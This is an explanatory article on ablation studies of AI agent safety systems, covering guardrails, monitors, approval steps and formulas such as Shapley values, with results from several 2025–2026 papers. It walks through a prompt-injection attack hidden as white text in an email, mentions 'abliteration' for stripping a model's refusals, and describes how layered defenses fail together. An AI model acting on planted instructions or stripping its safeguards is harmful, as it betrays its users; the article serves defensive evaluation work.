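# Ablation studies of agent safety systems, and why their results are kept out of rankings

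## What an ablation study is and what an agent safety system consists of

An ablation study is an experiment in which researchers remove or alter one part of a system, rerun the same test and compare the results to learn what that part contributes. Biologists have long used this method, and AI researchers adopted it and its name in the 1970s. More recently, they have applied it to the protections around AI agents, which are language models that act through tools such as email, files, a browser or a command line. A mistaken or manipulated agent can do real damage, so developers tend to surround it with several protections. It is hard to tell from a single test score for the whole system which of them are effective.

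An ablation study can tell them apart, but researchers have to build cut-down versions of the system that nobody intends to use. Those versions get scores that look just like the ones in the ranking of a benchmark (a fixed set of test cases with scoring rules), so the people who run benchmarks have reason to report the ablation scores separately.

### An email assistant and its protections

A user of a hypothetical email assistant asks it to find the plumber's invoice and forward it to their accountant. One message in the inbox, supposedly from a parcel service, contains white text on a white background instructing the assistant to send all password-reset emails to an outside address and then delete the copies. The model receives the user's request and the inbox contents as one stream of text, and it may treat the planted text as another instruction. Security researchers call this kind of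 attack prompt injection.

An input filter scans the message before it reaches the model. The filter is often a small classifier that scores each piece of text and removes or flags anything above a threshold. Unusual wording might get past it, but white letters don't help the attacker because the filter processes the characters, not their color.

If the line gets through, the model may still ignore it, because developers train models to treat text inside documents as information, not as orders. That training is also a protection, although it is part of the model and can't be switched off. If it fails too, the model might propose a tool call to send the four messages to the specified address.

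A tool call is a request, written as text, that a separate piece of software called the harness carries out. The harness also feeds the model its context and records the outcome of each call. Several protections in the harness act after the model requests a call and before the harness runs it. A permission check compares the call with fixed rules, for example that the assistant may send mail only to people in the user's address book. An action check also considers what the message is for, typically by giving a second language model the user's request and the proposed call and having it judge whether the call serves the request. Forwarding password resets doesn't help find an invoice, so a working action check blocks the call. If the attacker had taken over the account of a colleague in the address book, the permission check would have let the call through, and of these two checks only the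 action check could have stopped it.

The next part is the approval step, in which the harness pauses, shows the user what the assistant is about to do and waits for a yes or no. The protection this gives depends on how carefully the user checks each request.

A monitor follows the record of the whole session and looks for patterns that no single call would reveal, such as reading a lot of security mail, sending some of it out and deleting the copies. When it finds one, it raises an alarm or suspends the session. The mail may already have been sent by then, so the next step is repair. An administrator cuts off the assistant's access to the mailbox and restores the deleted copies, and the user changes the passwords. Nobody can unsend the four messages, but the links in them no longer work.

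An agent safety system is the model plus the parts around it that prevent, detect or undo harmful actions. Guardrails are the parts that inspect an agent's inputs or proposed actions and can change or block them. In the example, these are the input filter, the permission check and the action check. People often call the monitor and the approval step guardrails too, but the narrower meaning is useful when researchers switch parts off one at a time. Some developers also add an advisor model, which the agent can consult before a risky step.

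### What a test measures

To test the assistant, researchers need a set of attacks, say 200 inboxes with a planted instruction in each, and a set of ordinary tasks, say 100 requests with nothing malicious in them.

The attack success rate is the share of attack cases in which the attacker reaches the goal, so a lower rate is safer. If the password emails end up at the outside address in 8 of the 200 cases, the rate is 4%. An attack counts as failed even if the model obeyed the planted line, as long as the permission check then stopped the call.

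Utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent still completes. If the agent does what the user asked, such as sending the accountant the right invoice, in 80 of the 100 ordinary cases, utility is 80%. Researchers need this second number because safety alone is easy to achieve. An assistant that refuses to open any mail has an attack success rate of zero, but it also fails every task that requires reading mail.

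Researchers first run the full system, which is the assistant as its makers intend it to be used, with every part switched on, on both piles of cases. Then they switch off only the action check and run the same cases again. The assistant without its action check is an ablated variant, which is built for the experiment and which nobody should use. Each configuration in such an experiment is called an arm, so this experiment has two arms.

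The second arm is needed because the logs of the first don't show what would have happened without the filter. Suppose the input filter removed the planted line in 150 of the 200 attack cases. Without it, the model might have ignored most of those lines anyway, or the permission check might have blocked the resulting calls. To find out how many of the 150 attacks would have succeeded, somebody has to turn the filter off and send the same messages through again.

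### Two questions that look like one

People who test safety systems usually want to know either which complete system does best under common rules or which part of one system produces its result. They need a ranking for the first question and an ablation study for the second. Each system in a ranking is a leaderboard entry, meaning a complete system that its makers submit for comparison with others under the benchmark's rules. Rankings and ablation studies are easy to confuse because both report attack success rates and utilities in tables.

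The numbers below are invented.

| Configuration | Attack success rate | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant A, full system | 4% | 80% |
| Assistant A without its action check | 12% | 86% |
| Assistant B, full system | 8% | 84% |

Suppose the benchmark ranks systems that complete at least 75% of the legitimate tasks by attack success rate, lowest first. The first and third rows then place A ahead of B, but they don't explain why. B may use a different model, harness and filter, in which case the four-point gap would reflect all of those differences combined. Even if B has no action check, nobody can attribute A's lead to having one.

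The first and second rows show the effect of the action check. Without it, A's attack success rate is eight points higher and its utility is six points higher. So the check stops some attacks but also interferes with legitimate work, perhaps by blocking a few unusual but harmless requests. This comparison is useful for deciding whether to keep the check, but it has no bearing on whether A is better than B.

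Comparing the second and third rows is mostly confusing. B beats the ablated version of A, by 8% to 12%, but this means little because nobody is offering that version for use. The two rows also differ in too many ways to show what any one part does. Sorting the table by utility makes the problem worse because it puts the ablated variant first.

A ranking compares different systems on the same cases under the same rules, so an outsider can run one without access to the systems' internals. An ablation changes one part of a system and holds everything else constant, so whoever runs it must be able to modify the system. Often only the makers can do that, and they have a stake in the result.

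### Where the method comes from

In biology, ablation means removing or destroying tissue to find out what it did. *Ablation of a Robot's Brain* (2018), which applies the idea to artificial neural networks, dates the practice back more than two hundred years, to early experiments on brains. Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, brought the word into computing with a tutorial on speech understanding systems, written for a 1974 symposium and printed in 1975. His problem was that engineers had deliberately built each part of such a system but still couldn't tell how much any one part contributed to the whole.

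Newell's method requires that the system keep running, even if less well, when a part is missing. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), a critique of how AI researchers use benchmarks, includes the same condition when it describes the technique. Researchers remove components one by one and test what remains, as far as they can without disabling the system completely. The email assistant meets this condition for most of its protections, since it can still read and send mail without its input filter and monitor. But without the model or the harness there is no agent left to test, so researchers can't measure what either contributes by removing it.

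Paul Cohen and Adele Howe's 1988 guide to evaluating AI research treats "ablation and substitution studies" as one family. Many AI systems at the time were so brittle that they failed when a component was removed. For these systems, Cohen and Howe suggested replacing the supposedly smart component with a dumb one, for example using an exhaustive search instead of a sophisticated control strategy. In the email assistant, the second language model in the action check could likewise be replaced with a list of forbidden words. If the attack success rate hardly changes, the word list does the job about as well as the language model and costs the owner less.

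Cohen and Howe also saw little value in ablations that only confirm that a part does something. Their example was a program's cache, its store of results for reuse. Removing the cache will predictably have some effect, so it is more useful to learn whether all types of problem suffer equally and, if not, why. Similarly, learning that more attacks on the assistant succeed without the filter would tell a developer little. Learning that nearly all the extra successes come from instructions hidden in attachments would be more useful, because it would show what the filter is good for. Cohen and Howe describe running 125 experiments on different configurations of a mechanical design program because they had no other way to see how its components affected one another.

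In the same year, Langley's editorial in the journal *Machine Learning*, *Machine Learning as an Experimental Science* (1988), discussed both questions. Researchers can compare entirely different learning methods on the same tasks, which is the ranking question. Or they can study the parts of one method through what Langley called "lesions", running the system with and without a component and measuring the difference. Langley added that a component that does not aid the overall process "can be safely omitted". This is a sensible first guess, but it fails when two parts do the same job and each covers for the loss of the other.

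In the editorial, Langley also advised researchers to compare a score with what a simple strategy would get before judging it impressive. If 90% of all cases belong to one class, a program can reach 90% accuracy by naming that class every time, so a learning method with 91% is only slightly better. Safety testers could make the same comparison. If the assistant's bare model already resists 95 of 100 attacks, a full system that resists 96 has a high score but gains very little from its guardrails.

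Experiments on agents need repeated runs and statistical tests because language models normally choose their words partly at random. The same assistant can forward the password emails in one run and ignore the planted line in the next, even if nobody has changed anything. The editorial is out of date on this point, at least for agents. Langley held that machine learning could usually do without such runs and tests, since the experimenter controls the algorithm completely and, with artificial data, the environment too.

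Thirty years later, Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt complained in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) that papers often fail to identify the source of their gains. Researchers would change many things at once and report the improvement without a proper ablation, when sometimes a single change or more careful tuning of the settings was responsible. The same complaint could easily apply to safety systems. Suppose that a company releases its assistant with a new model and three new guardrails, and the attack success rate falls from 20% to 5%. The new model alone may have caused the drop, in which case every user now waits for three extra checks that add nothing. The organizers of at least one evaluation campaign made ablation tests compulsory.

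The word "ablation" has become a loose term. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (2025), which studies image-recognition networks by disabling parts of them, notes that deep learning researchers apply it to a wide range of experiments meant to show that something improves performance. Some of this looseness is harmless. *AblationBench* (2025), a test of how well language models can plan ablations for research papers, includes a reminder in its instructions that an ablation can change a part as well as remove it, and Cohen and Howe would have accepted that use.

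Ablation also has two related uses outside the study of agent safety systems. Researchers who study the inside of a neural network disable individual units or layers to see what they represent, whereas an ablation of a safety system normally changes the parts around the model or replaces the whole model. "Abliteration", a blend of "ablation" and "obliteration", alters a model's internals so that people can use a version that no longer refuses requests but keeps its other abilities.

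## How a component is switched off and what must stay the same

"The assistant without its action check" could mean several assistants. A developer might delete the check, so that every proposed call goes straight to the harness, or keep it running but approve every call regardless of its output. They might also replace its language model with a list of forbidden words, let it warn the user without blocking anything, or stop showing it the user's original request. Testing each version measures something different, and the scores can differ widely.

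### Deleting a part or overruling it

Deleting a component is meant to show how the system would perform if nobody had ever added it. Whoever runs the study must then decide what happens to the cases the component used to handle. Suppose the harness sends only doubtful calls to the action check. With the check deleted, the harness can block all of those calls, which makes the assistant look very safe without the check, or run them all, which makes the check look indispensable.

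In *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) measured how much the definition of "off" matters. They studied BARBICAN, a gateway from their own research group that screens an agent's inputs for prompt injection. Its early stages score each input, and those with middling scores go to a small classifier called the arbitrator. Of 25,000 test prompts, 7,453 had middling scores. Deleting the arbitrator changed between 12 and 674 of the gateway's final decisions, depending on the definition of "off".

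They then left the arbitrator in place and overwrote its verdict with a constant, for example "harmless" for every input. This measures only how much the arbitrator's verdicts matter when the rest of the system stays the same. They affected at most 152 decisions, because other rules block almost everything in the middle band regardless of the verdict. All 152 inputs were attacks, so a "harmless" verdict could only let an attack through. Deletion could give a much larger figure because it also removed the rule that picks inputs for the arbitrator and the rule for inputs that the arbitrator leaves unresolved.

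Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş also repaired a fault in how the arbitrator read text and, in another run, swapped in a much stronger classifier. Neither change made much difference to the gateway's output. A developer who bought a better classifier because of the 674 changed decisions would have wasted the money. These figures come from a single gateway, although a simulation with public classifiers gave the same result whenever the earlier stages sent the classifier almost nothing but attacks. The ambiguity about deletion is common. Of the 19 layered defenses in their sample, 16 were evaluated by removing or isolating parts, and only one evaluation fully stated what happened to a deleted part's inputs.

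Many developers use a bypass flag, a setting that makes the software skip a part while leaving it installed. Every arm then runs the same program, and the comparison shows what the part's decisions change when the rest of the system is ready to act on them. In *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, Sohail and Haider (2026) built three such flags into a layer between a language model and a business application. One flag shows the model every action in the application, including those the user has no permission for. Another skips the check on an action's details, such as missing fields. The third leaves the approval step in place but approves every planned workflow immediately instead of waiting for a person.

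### Simpler substitutes and less authority

Replacing a component with a simpler substitute shows whether the sophisticated version is worth using, a comparison Cohen and Howe recommended in 1988. In *AIR*, Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) used such a substitute to test a system that responds to incidents caused by an agent. After each step, the agent checks written rules to see if something has gone wrong. For example, if a sensitive file has been copied to an unprotected folder, one rule tells the agent to delete the copy and look for others. The agent then writes a new guardrail rule to block similar plans.

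In one ablation, Xiao and colleagues deleted the repair instructions from the rules and left the agent to work out its own repair. The share of successful repairs fell from 92.3% to 81.0% for an agent in a simulated physical environment, and from 97.7% to 76.6% for an agent operating a web browser. Repairs also took about 30% longer in both settings. Written instructions therefore seem to work better than improvisation, but the experiment can't show how much repair helps compared with no repair, because the agent attempts a repair in both conditions.

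The two arms also didn't face the same incidents. For the browser agent, 97.7% works out to 43 of 44 incidents and 76.6% to 36 of 47. An incident occurs only when the agent does something harmful, which can vary from run to run even if the tasks are identical. Some of the gap might therefore come from one arm having incidents that were harder to clean up, but that probably doesn't explain the full 21-point difference.

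The other ablation concerns writing new guardrail rules. Xiao and colleagues ran the same sample of tasks three times, starting without guardrail rules and letting the agent add or refine them as incidents occurred.

| Agent | Tasks | Incidents, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes and runs code | 100 | 54 | 6 | 0 |
| Acts in a simulated physical environment | 100 | 67 | 5 | 2 |
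| Operates a browser | 50 | 8 | 1 | 0 |

The paper describes this as an ablation that removes rule-writing, but that would require an arm that runs all three rounds without any new rules. The paper uses the first round as the baseline instead. This is probably good enough for the first two agents, since chance alone is very unlikely to reduce incidents from 54 to 6. A bigger problem is that the rounds reuse the same tasks, so a rule may have been tested on the same task that prompted it. The code-writing agent finished with only nine rules, which suggests that each one covers more than a single task. Still, only tests on new tasks could properly support the claim that the rules protect against new incidents.

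Researchers can also keep a component but remove some of its power, which separates the effect of what it notices from the effect of what it can stop. *NRT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on language models that operate a control room, includes a safety advisor with four settings. The advisor can be absent, give advice only, veto an action unless the operator documents a reason for overriding it, or issue a final veto. Comparing the first two settings shows whether the operators heed warnings, and comparing the second with the fourth shows what the power to block adds. For the email assistant, the equivalent would be a monitor that raises an alarm but can't suspend the session. If just as few attacks succeed that way, the owner can drop the suspensions and spare the user some interruptions from false alarms.

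### Removing half of a part

Some components do two jobs, and researchers may want to know which matters more. In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined this question in a recovery system for agents on long engineering tasks. At each of the model's decisions, AgentRewind saves a checkpoint of the agent's context (the record of the session that the model reads) and its workspace (its folder of files). An agent that gets stuck can pick an earlier checkpoint. AgentRewind then restores both and adds a note, which the agent wrote before going back, about what it learned from the failed attempt.

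All the ablated variants worked on the same 82 tasks with the same model, GPT-5.4, and each differed from the full system in one setting. The last row below comes from the paper's main comparison, where the agent could only continue from its current state.

| Configuration | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Context not restored | 65.9% |
| No note about the failed attempt | 51.2% |
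| Workspace not restored | 43.9% |
| No rewinding at all | 62.2% |

Zhuang and colleagues correctly point out that losing the workspace restore does the most damage, but the last row makes that result harder to interpret. The whole rewind feature adds 25.6 points, while removing only its workspace half loses 43.9, so the larger figure would be an odd measure of what that half contributes.

The remaining half probably stopped working properly. If the agent's context goes back 20 steps but its files don't, the context may show a configuration file as intact when the agent deleted it in the abandoned attempt. The agent would have done better without rewinding. The same applies to the variant without the note, in which the agent returns to an earlier point with no record of what it has already tried. So the result is good evidence against installing only half of AgentRewind, but a poor estimate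 of how much restoring files contributes by itself.

A common fault in ablation studies is that removing one part breaks another that depends on it, so the score reflects both losses. *NRT-Bench* has ten optional guardrail layers, which users can switch on and off only within limits that reflect the layers' dependencies. One layer is a separate veto channel for the safety advisor, which presumably has no function when the advisor is absent.

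With automatic approval in Sohail and Haider's system, every workflow with several steps failed, such as creating a client and then an invoice for that client. The model sent all the actions in rapid succession, and Sohail and Haider suspect that the pause for approval had also been spacing the actions out. A variant that approves each action automatically after a delay of several seconds could test this, because it would remove the person's judgment but keep the pause.

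### Changing only the words

Instructions are also parts of a system, and researchers can ablate a single sentence. Chen (2026), in *Institutional Red-Teaming*, studied a game in which three agents each decide how much of their resources to contribute to a common fund. If the fund falls short of its target, a rule determines which agent is eliminated. Elimination represents consequences such as throttling an agent or shutting it down.

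The main experiment covered 228 starting positions, five rules and seven models. Changing the rule moved the average share of eliminated agents by 22 to 58 percentage points within every model. But a new rule changes both what each agent stands to lose and the text it reads, and this experiment can't separate the two effects. Chen therefore ran a smaller experiment with GPT-5.1, using the rule that eliminates the poorest agent. In one arm, the prompt named the poorest agent as the one to be eliminated. In the other, Chen deleted that sentence but left the rule in force. In single-round games, the poorest agent was eliminated 81% of the time with the sentence and 22% without it.

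Chen concludes that naming the victim causes the targeting and that the payoffs do not. The effect is strikingly large, but the conclusion goes a little too far. An agent that reads that the poorest will go can work out that it may safely keep its own money. Without that sentence, it has to worry that it might be the one to go. The payoffs stayed the same in the game's code, but the agents no longer knew them, so the deletion removed information as well as a name. Another of Chen's arms suggests that the information matters. It toned down the dramatic language but still told the agents who would go, and targeting barely changed, at 84% compared with 87% in the matching control.

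The effect was much weaker in games with three rounds, where targeting fell from 87% to 65%. Chen attributes this mainly to agents inferring the hidden rule from the eliminations they observe, and about two thirds of the reasoning records after a first elimination contain such an inference. However, the drop was about as small in the first round alone (24 points, compared with 22 over the whole game), before agents had any eliminations to learn from. Chen also mentions that agents in a longer game lose little by waiting before they pay, which fits the first-round figure better.

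### What must stay the same

Holding everything else constant means checking at least the seven items in the table below. Researchers sometimes remove pieces of the attack instead, but when they study the defense, the attacks must also stay the same.

| Hold fixed | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|
| Model version | The provider updates the model between two arms, and the update changes the score. |
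| Prompts | One arm gets clearer instructions or an extra reminder to be careful. |
| Decoding settings, which control how randomly the model picks its words | One arm behaves more erratically. |
| Test cases | One arm gets easier attacks. |
| Judge, the person or program that decides whether an attack succeeded | The same outcome counts as a success in one arm and a failure in the other. |
| Limits on time and steps | A slower arm runs out of time, and its unfinished work counts as failure. |
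| Wrapper code | Differences in how the software handles tools look like effects of the defense. |

The safest way to hold the model version fixed is to rerun the full system alongside its variants instead of copying its score from an older table. Chen did this for the wording experiment, rerunning the original wording with the same model version and starting positions.

Arms given the same tasks may still face different cases, as the incidents in *AIR* show. Parts that act late in a session, such as monitors and repair tools, face whatever situation the agent has created by then. Zhuang and colleagues solve this problem well in a separate experiment. They collected 50 runs in which the agent had failed repeatedly, copied its context and files at that point, and continued each run from there both with and without rewinding. The agent recovered in 30% of cases with rewinding and 8% without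 it.

The judge is easiest to hold fixed when it is an ordinary program. The checks in *AgentRewind* use code to inspect the final files, so identical files get identical verdicts. In *AIR*, people decided whether an incident had occurred and whether the repair had worked. Human judges may notice things a program would miss, but their standards can drift, and it helps if they don't know which arm of the study they are judging.

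Time limits are trickier because a component may legitimately change how long the work takes. A tight limit in *AIR* would have penalized the slower, improvised repairs for being late as well as for being worse. Zhuang and colleagues set no limit on time or steps and ended a run after five consecutive submissions that failed the same check. This treats slow and fast arms alike, but four times a command hung waiting for input, and the researchers had to kill it and run the task again.

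Sometimes the prompts can't stay entirely fixed. An agent needs to know that it can rewind, so the full AgentRewind adds instructions about rewinding and, after a failed submission, a request to consider going back. The arm without rewinding gets neither, so some of the 25.6-point gain could in principle come from being asked to stop and think. The experiment with the 50 failed runs is a cleaner comparison because both arms received the same request to rethink, and only one was also told that it could go back.

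An arm with no defenses should still run inside the same wrapper as the complete system. The wrapper is the harness plus the code that connects it to the guardrails and the test. It may shorten long emails, retry failed tool calls or reword error messages for reasons unrelated to safety. Suppose it cuts off every email after 2,000 characters, and an attacker's planted line comes after that point. The attack then fails even with every guardrail off. If a researcher instead runs the undefended assistant in a plainer harness that passes on the whole email, the attack may succeed, and the researcher will wrongly credit the guardrails with stopping it in the complete system. The no-defense arm in *PACE* (2026), a study of permission controls for agents, avoids this error by keeping the complete system's runner, case selection and scoring and changing only the switches for the protective layers.

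### Bundles and parts with no off switch

A single part in a diagram may be a bundle of several parts in the code. BARBICAN's arbitrator came with its own routing and fallback rules, and Chen's sentence contained both a name and a fact. Zhuang and colleagues tested another bundle when they had a guardrail model review each of the agent's actions before it ran. With GPT-5.4, the share of completed tasks fell from 62.2% to 34.1%. The guardrail model's caution may not explain the whole drop, because the wrapper also blocks an action whenever the model crashes or gives an unreadable reply. The completion rate doesn't show how much of the drop comes from those failures, but adding an arm in which they let the action through would. Researchers who can't split a bundle can at least attribute the result to the whole bundle.

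Some parts have no off switch. The application in Sohail and Haider's study keeps its customers' data in separate workspaces, and its server and database code confine every request to the workspaces the user belongs to. The three flags act on the layer between the model and the application, so they can't disable this check. All three cross-workspace tasks ended safely whether the flags were on or off. This confirms that the check works but doesn't show how much it adds, because no arm of the study lacked it. Sohail and Haider would have to alter the application's server to find out, preferably on a copy filled with invented data. The alternative is to treat such a part as a fixed feature of the setting and limit the conclusions to systems that have it. *NRT-Bench* treats one of its classifiers this way, as an always-active part of the environment.

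For the three layers that have flags, Sohail and Haider sensibly propose switching on one flag at a time, comparing each run with the full system, and tabulating each layer's effect on every safety outcome. They leave these runs to future work, so the table has no results yet. They did compare the full system with a version that had all three flags on. The full system completed 23 of 25 tasks with no unsafe actions, while the stripped version completed 17 and made two harmful changes, both to the wrong client's data.

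This shows that the three layers together made a difference on those 25 tasks. Sohail and Haider also list as confirmed their hypothesis that disabling a layer increases only the failures that layer targets, but a run with all three flags on can't confirm that. They say two safeguards could have caught the wrong-client changes: the approval step and the step that asks the user which of several similarly named clients they mean. Neither worked as intended in the stripped version, so its two harmful changes can't be attributed to either one.

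## How a component's contribution is calculated

To measure how much each layer of a system like Sohail and Haider's contributes, researchers need to test more combinations of parts and use a formula that turns the scores into one number per part. Several formulas are in use, and they agree when the effects of the parts simply add up. But safety parts often do overlapping work, and then a part can look essential under one formula and worthless under another, even with the same data.

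### The formulas

Let a(S) be the attack success rate when the parts in the set S are on and the other parts under study are off. The benefit of S is

v(S) = a(no parts) − a(S),

which is the number of percentage points by which those parts lower the attack success rate. It is negative if they help the attacker. The arm with no parts still has its model and harness, so v(S) leaves out the attacks that the model would have resisted anyway.

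This invented example uses the email assistant again, with an input filter and an action check as the parts under study. 40% of attacks succeed with neither part, 20% with only the filter, 10% with only the check and 5% with both. The filter alone therefore lowers the success rate by 20 percentage points, the check alone by 30, and the two together by 35.

Leave-one-out measures a part by removing it from the full system:

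leave-one-out(i) = v(all parts) − v(all parts except i).

The filter gets 35 − 30 = 5 points and the check gets 35 − 20 = 15. Add-one-in measures a part by adding it to a system that has none of the others:

add-one-in(i) = v(i).

With this formula, the filter gets 20 points and the check gets 30. Both formulas are correct, but they are useful for different decisions. An owner deciding whether to uninstall the filter needs the 5, while an owner with a bare assistant who can add only one part needs the 20 and the 30. Neither pair of numbers divides the total benefit of 35 points between the two parts, since the first pair adds up to 20 and the second to 50.

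The interaction between two parts measures the gap between what they do together and what they do separately:

interaction(i, j) = v(i, j) − v(i) − v(j).

The interaction here is 35 − 20 − 30 = −15. A negative interaction means the two parts achieve less together than the sum of what each achieves alone, and a positive one means they achieve more. If the system has a third part k, researchers can repeat the calculation with k switched on, as v(i, j, k) − v(i, k) − v(j, k) + v(k), and the answer may change.

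A part's Shapley value is the effect of adding it, averaged over every order in which the parts could be added. The filter adds 20 points if it comes first and 5 if it comes after the check, so its Shapley value is 12.5. The check adds 30 points if it comes first and 15 if it comes after the filter, so its value is 22.5. Shapley values always add up to the combined effect of all the parts, which here is 35 points. The economist Lloyd Shapley introduced the idea in 1953 for dividing a payoff among people who earned it together, and *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) describes it as the only fair rule for doing so.

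With more parts, it is easier to go through the possible sets than through the orders. For n parts, the formula, which also appears in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), is

Shapley(i) = the sum, over every set S that doesn't contain i, of [s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where s is the number of parts in S. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the parts in S come before i. With three parts, it is 1/3 when i comes first, 1/6 for each of the two cases in which one particular part precedes it, and 1/3 when i comes last.

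The "parts" can be almost anything researchers can include or leave out. *See and Remember* (2026) applies Shapley values to the three modules of a web-browsing agent, and *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment* (2026) uses them to measure how much each type of attack contributes to a defense built from attack examples.

### Overlap between parts

Two parts can have a negative interaction without having the same blind spots, because they can't both get credit for stopping the same attack. In the example, the interaction is −15 even though the parts don't have the same blind spots. Of the attacks that succeed against the bare assistant, the filter misses half and the check misses a quarter. If these misses are unrelated, an eighth of the attacks should get past both, and an eighth of 40% is the 5% in the example.

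To find out whether two layers share blind spots, researchers have to compare their joint failures with what chance would produce. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for two layers that judge the same inputs:

share that gets past both = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)).

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of attacks that get past each layer, and ρ is the correlation between the layers' misses. People who recommend stacking defenses often assume that ρ is zero. For the filter and the check, ρ could be as high as 0.58. At that value, every attack that gets past the check also gets past the filter, so a quarter of the attacks would get past both, and the filter would stop nothing that the check misses.

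The formula doesn't cover layers that work in sequence, where an earlier layer can change what a later one receives. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven defenses against jailbreaks (prompts that lead a model to give harmful answers) and found that estimates based on measuring each layer separately understated how many attacks got past the full system.

The model also refuses some of the same attacks that the guardrails block. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) reports tests of one text guardrail on two openly available models, with 100 prompts per setting. When the guardrail was given the text the attacker actually sent, it accounted for only 41–45% of the safety usually credited to it, and the models accounted for the rest. When it was given the plain request behind the attack, which is never available in real use, its share was 99%. A weaker guardrail leaves more attacks for the model to refuse, so the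 published attack success rate can look stable while the guardrail gets much worse.

### Eight combinations of three parts

Researchers can calculate all of these measures by running a factorial design, which tests every combination of parts. The PACE study did this for three parts, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 arms. All three parts act just before the harness runs a tool call.

Path confinement (P) tracks where each piece of data came from. If untrusted or secret data could flow through the proposed call into an unsafe action, P searches for a place to cut the flow, and in practice it usually blocks the call. In the email example, the outside address came from a stranger's message, so P would block the password emails.

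Capability and effect verification (C) determines what the user's request authorizes, lists the concrete effects of the proposed call and runs nine checks on them. The user's request to send an invoice to the accountant doesn't authorize sending password emails to anyone else, so C would refuse the call too.

Boundary adaptation (B) changes how the system handles a call at the moment of execution, so that a doubtful call doesn't have to end in a refusal. Its main purpose is to keep the agent useful. *PACE* defines B less precisely than the other two parts, but B presumably includes call repairs that the developers specified in advance.

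The developers ran 1,167 cases from eight benchmarks through all eight arms with one model, Qwen-3.8-27B, and scored 9,336 outcomes. The cases are paired, meaning every arm received the same ones. The table shows attack success rates on two of the benchmarks. AgentDojo plants malicious instructions in the material an agent reads during everyday tasks such as banking and booking travel. PASB attacks a personal assistant, partly through its memory.

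| Parts switched on | AgentDojo, 198 cases | PASB, 58 cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 41.4% |
| P | 0% | 31.0% |
| C | 0% | 0% |
| B | 33.3% | 41.4% |
| P and C | 0% | 0% |
| P and B | 0% | 39.7% |
| C and B | 0% | 0% |
| P, C and B | 0% | 0% |

On AgentDojo, the benefit v is 37.4 points for every combination that contains P or C, and 37.4 − 33.3 = 4.1 points for B alone. Leave-one-out gives every part a contribution of zero because P and C each stop every attack on their own, and removing any one part leaves at least one of them in place.

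Add-one-in gives P 37.4 points, C 37.4 and B 4.1. These add up to 78.9, more than twice the total that the parts could achieve. Most of the excess comes from the interaction between P and C, which is 37.4 − 37.4 − 37.4 = −37.4. Whichever of the two is added second therefore contributes nothing.

The Shapley values use all six orders in which the parts can be added. Each row below shows one order and how many points each part adds when it joins the parts before it.

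| Order of adding | P adds | C adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, C, B | 37.4 | 0 | 0 |
| P, B, C | 37.4 | 0 | 0 |
| C, P, B | 0 | 37.4 | 0 |
| C, B, P | 0 | 37.4 | 0 |
| B, P, C | 33.3 | 0 | 4.1 |
| B, C, P | 0 | 33.3 | 4.1 |
| Average | 18.0 | 18.0 | 1.4 |

The formula with sets gives the same result. P's value is 37.4 / 3 (first) + 0 / 6 (after only C) + 33.3 / 6 (after only B) + 0 / 3 (last), which is 12.47 + 5.55, or about 18.0. The three components' values add up to 37.4, the whole drop in attack success, with none of it counted twice.

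### When removing a part changes nothing

Either P or C can be removed from PACE, but not both, because removing C after P raises the attack success rate from 0 to 33.3%. C is the better one to keep, since P without C also blocks most of the legitimate AgentDojo tasks. A developer who saw only the leave-one-out results might conclude that PACE needs none of its three parts and remove them all, following Langley's rule that a component that doesn't help can be safely omitted. The rule is safe only if the developer removes one component at a time and measures the remaining ones again after each removal.

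*ARGUS* (2025) describes a defense against instructions hidden in images, audio and video, and tests three variants, each missing one part. It concludes that the part that adapts the strength of the intervention could be removed in cases such as the video tests, and that the final filtering stage could be removed in applications where safety isn't critical. Both suggestions are suitably cautious, but someone building a low-stakes video application might follow both, and the study didn't test a variant with both parts removed.

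Leave-one-out works much better when the parts have different jobs. *AgentVisor* (2026) presents another defense against prompt injection, in which removing any one of three checks let more attacks through. Without the check on whether a tool call suits the user's task, the success rate of attacks placed directly in the prompt rose to 38.95%. Without the check that tracks untrusted data, the success rate of attacks hidden in the material the agent reads rose to 13.33%. Without the check for tampered details, that rate was 8.89%. No other part fully replaced the missing check, so the owner has good reason to keep all three.

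Many papers add parts one at a time in a single order and credit each part with the improvement at its step. On AgentDojo, this method would give all the credit to whichever of P and C was added first. *WARD* (2026) uses it for a guardrail that protects web agents. After combining two sources of training data, it adds training against attacks on the guardrail itself, then training against attackers who adapt to the guardrail. Detection improves as stages are added, and the paper concludes that every stage is necessary. That conclusion is too strong, because the paper doesn't test the later kind of training without the earlier one, and the later training might have produced much of the same gain by itself.

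### A benchmark where the formulas agree

The PASB results are easier to interpret. Every combination with C stops all the attacks, and no combination without C comes close. Leave-one-out gives C 39.7 points and the other two parts zero. Add-one-in gives C 41.4, P 10.4 and B zero. For the Shapley value of C, the four terms are:

- 41.4 / 3 = 13.8 when C comes first
- (41.4 − 10.4) / 6 = 5.2 when only P comes before it
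- 41.4 / 6 = 6.9 when only B comes before it
- (41.4 − 1.7) / 3 = 13.2 when C comes last

C therefore contributes 39.1 points. The same calculation gives P about 3.8 and B about −1.5. B's value is negative because more attacks succeed against P and B together than against P alone. That difference is only five of the 58 cases, too few to conclude that B is harmful. C's lead is far too large to depend on a few cases.

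The abstract of *PACE* credits effect verification (C) with most of the security gains in the ablation. PASB supports this claim, but AgentDojo doesn't, because P and C have identical results there under every formula. The table below gives the Shapley values for six benchmarks, calculated from the published rates. The full system stops every attack on all six, so each row adds up, apart from rounding, to the attack success rate with none of the components in place.

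| Benchmark | Attack success with no parts | P | C | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASB | 41.4% | 3.8 | 39.1 | −1.5 |
| AgentDojo | 37.4% | 18.0 | 18.0 | 1.4 |
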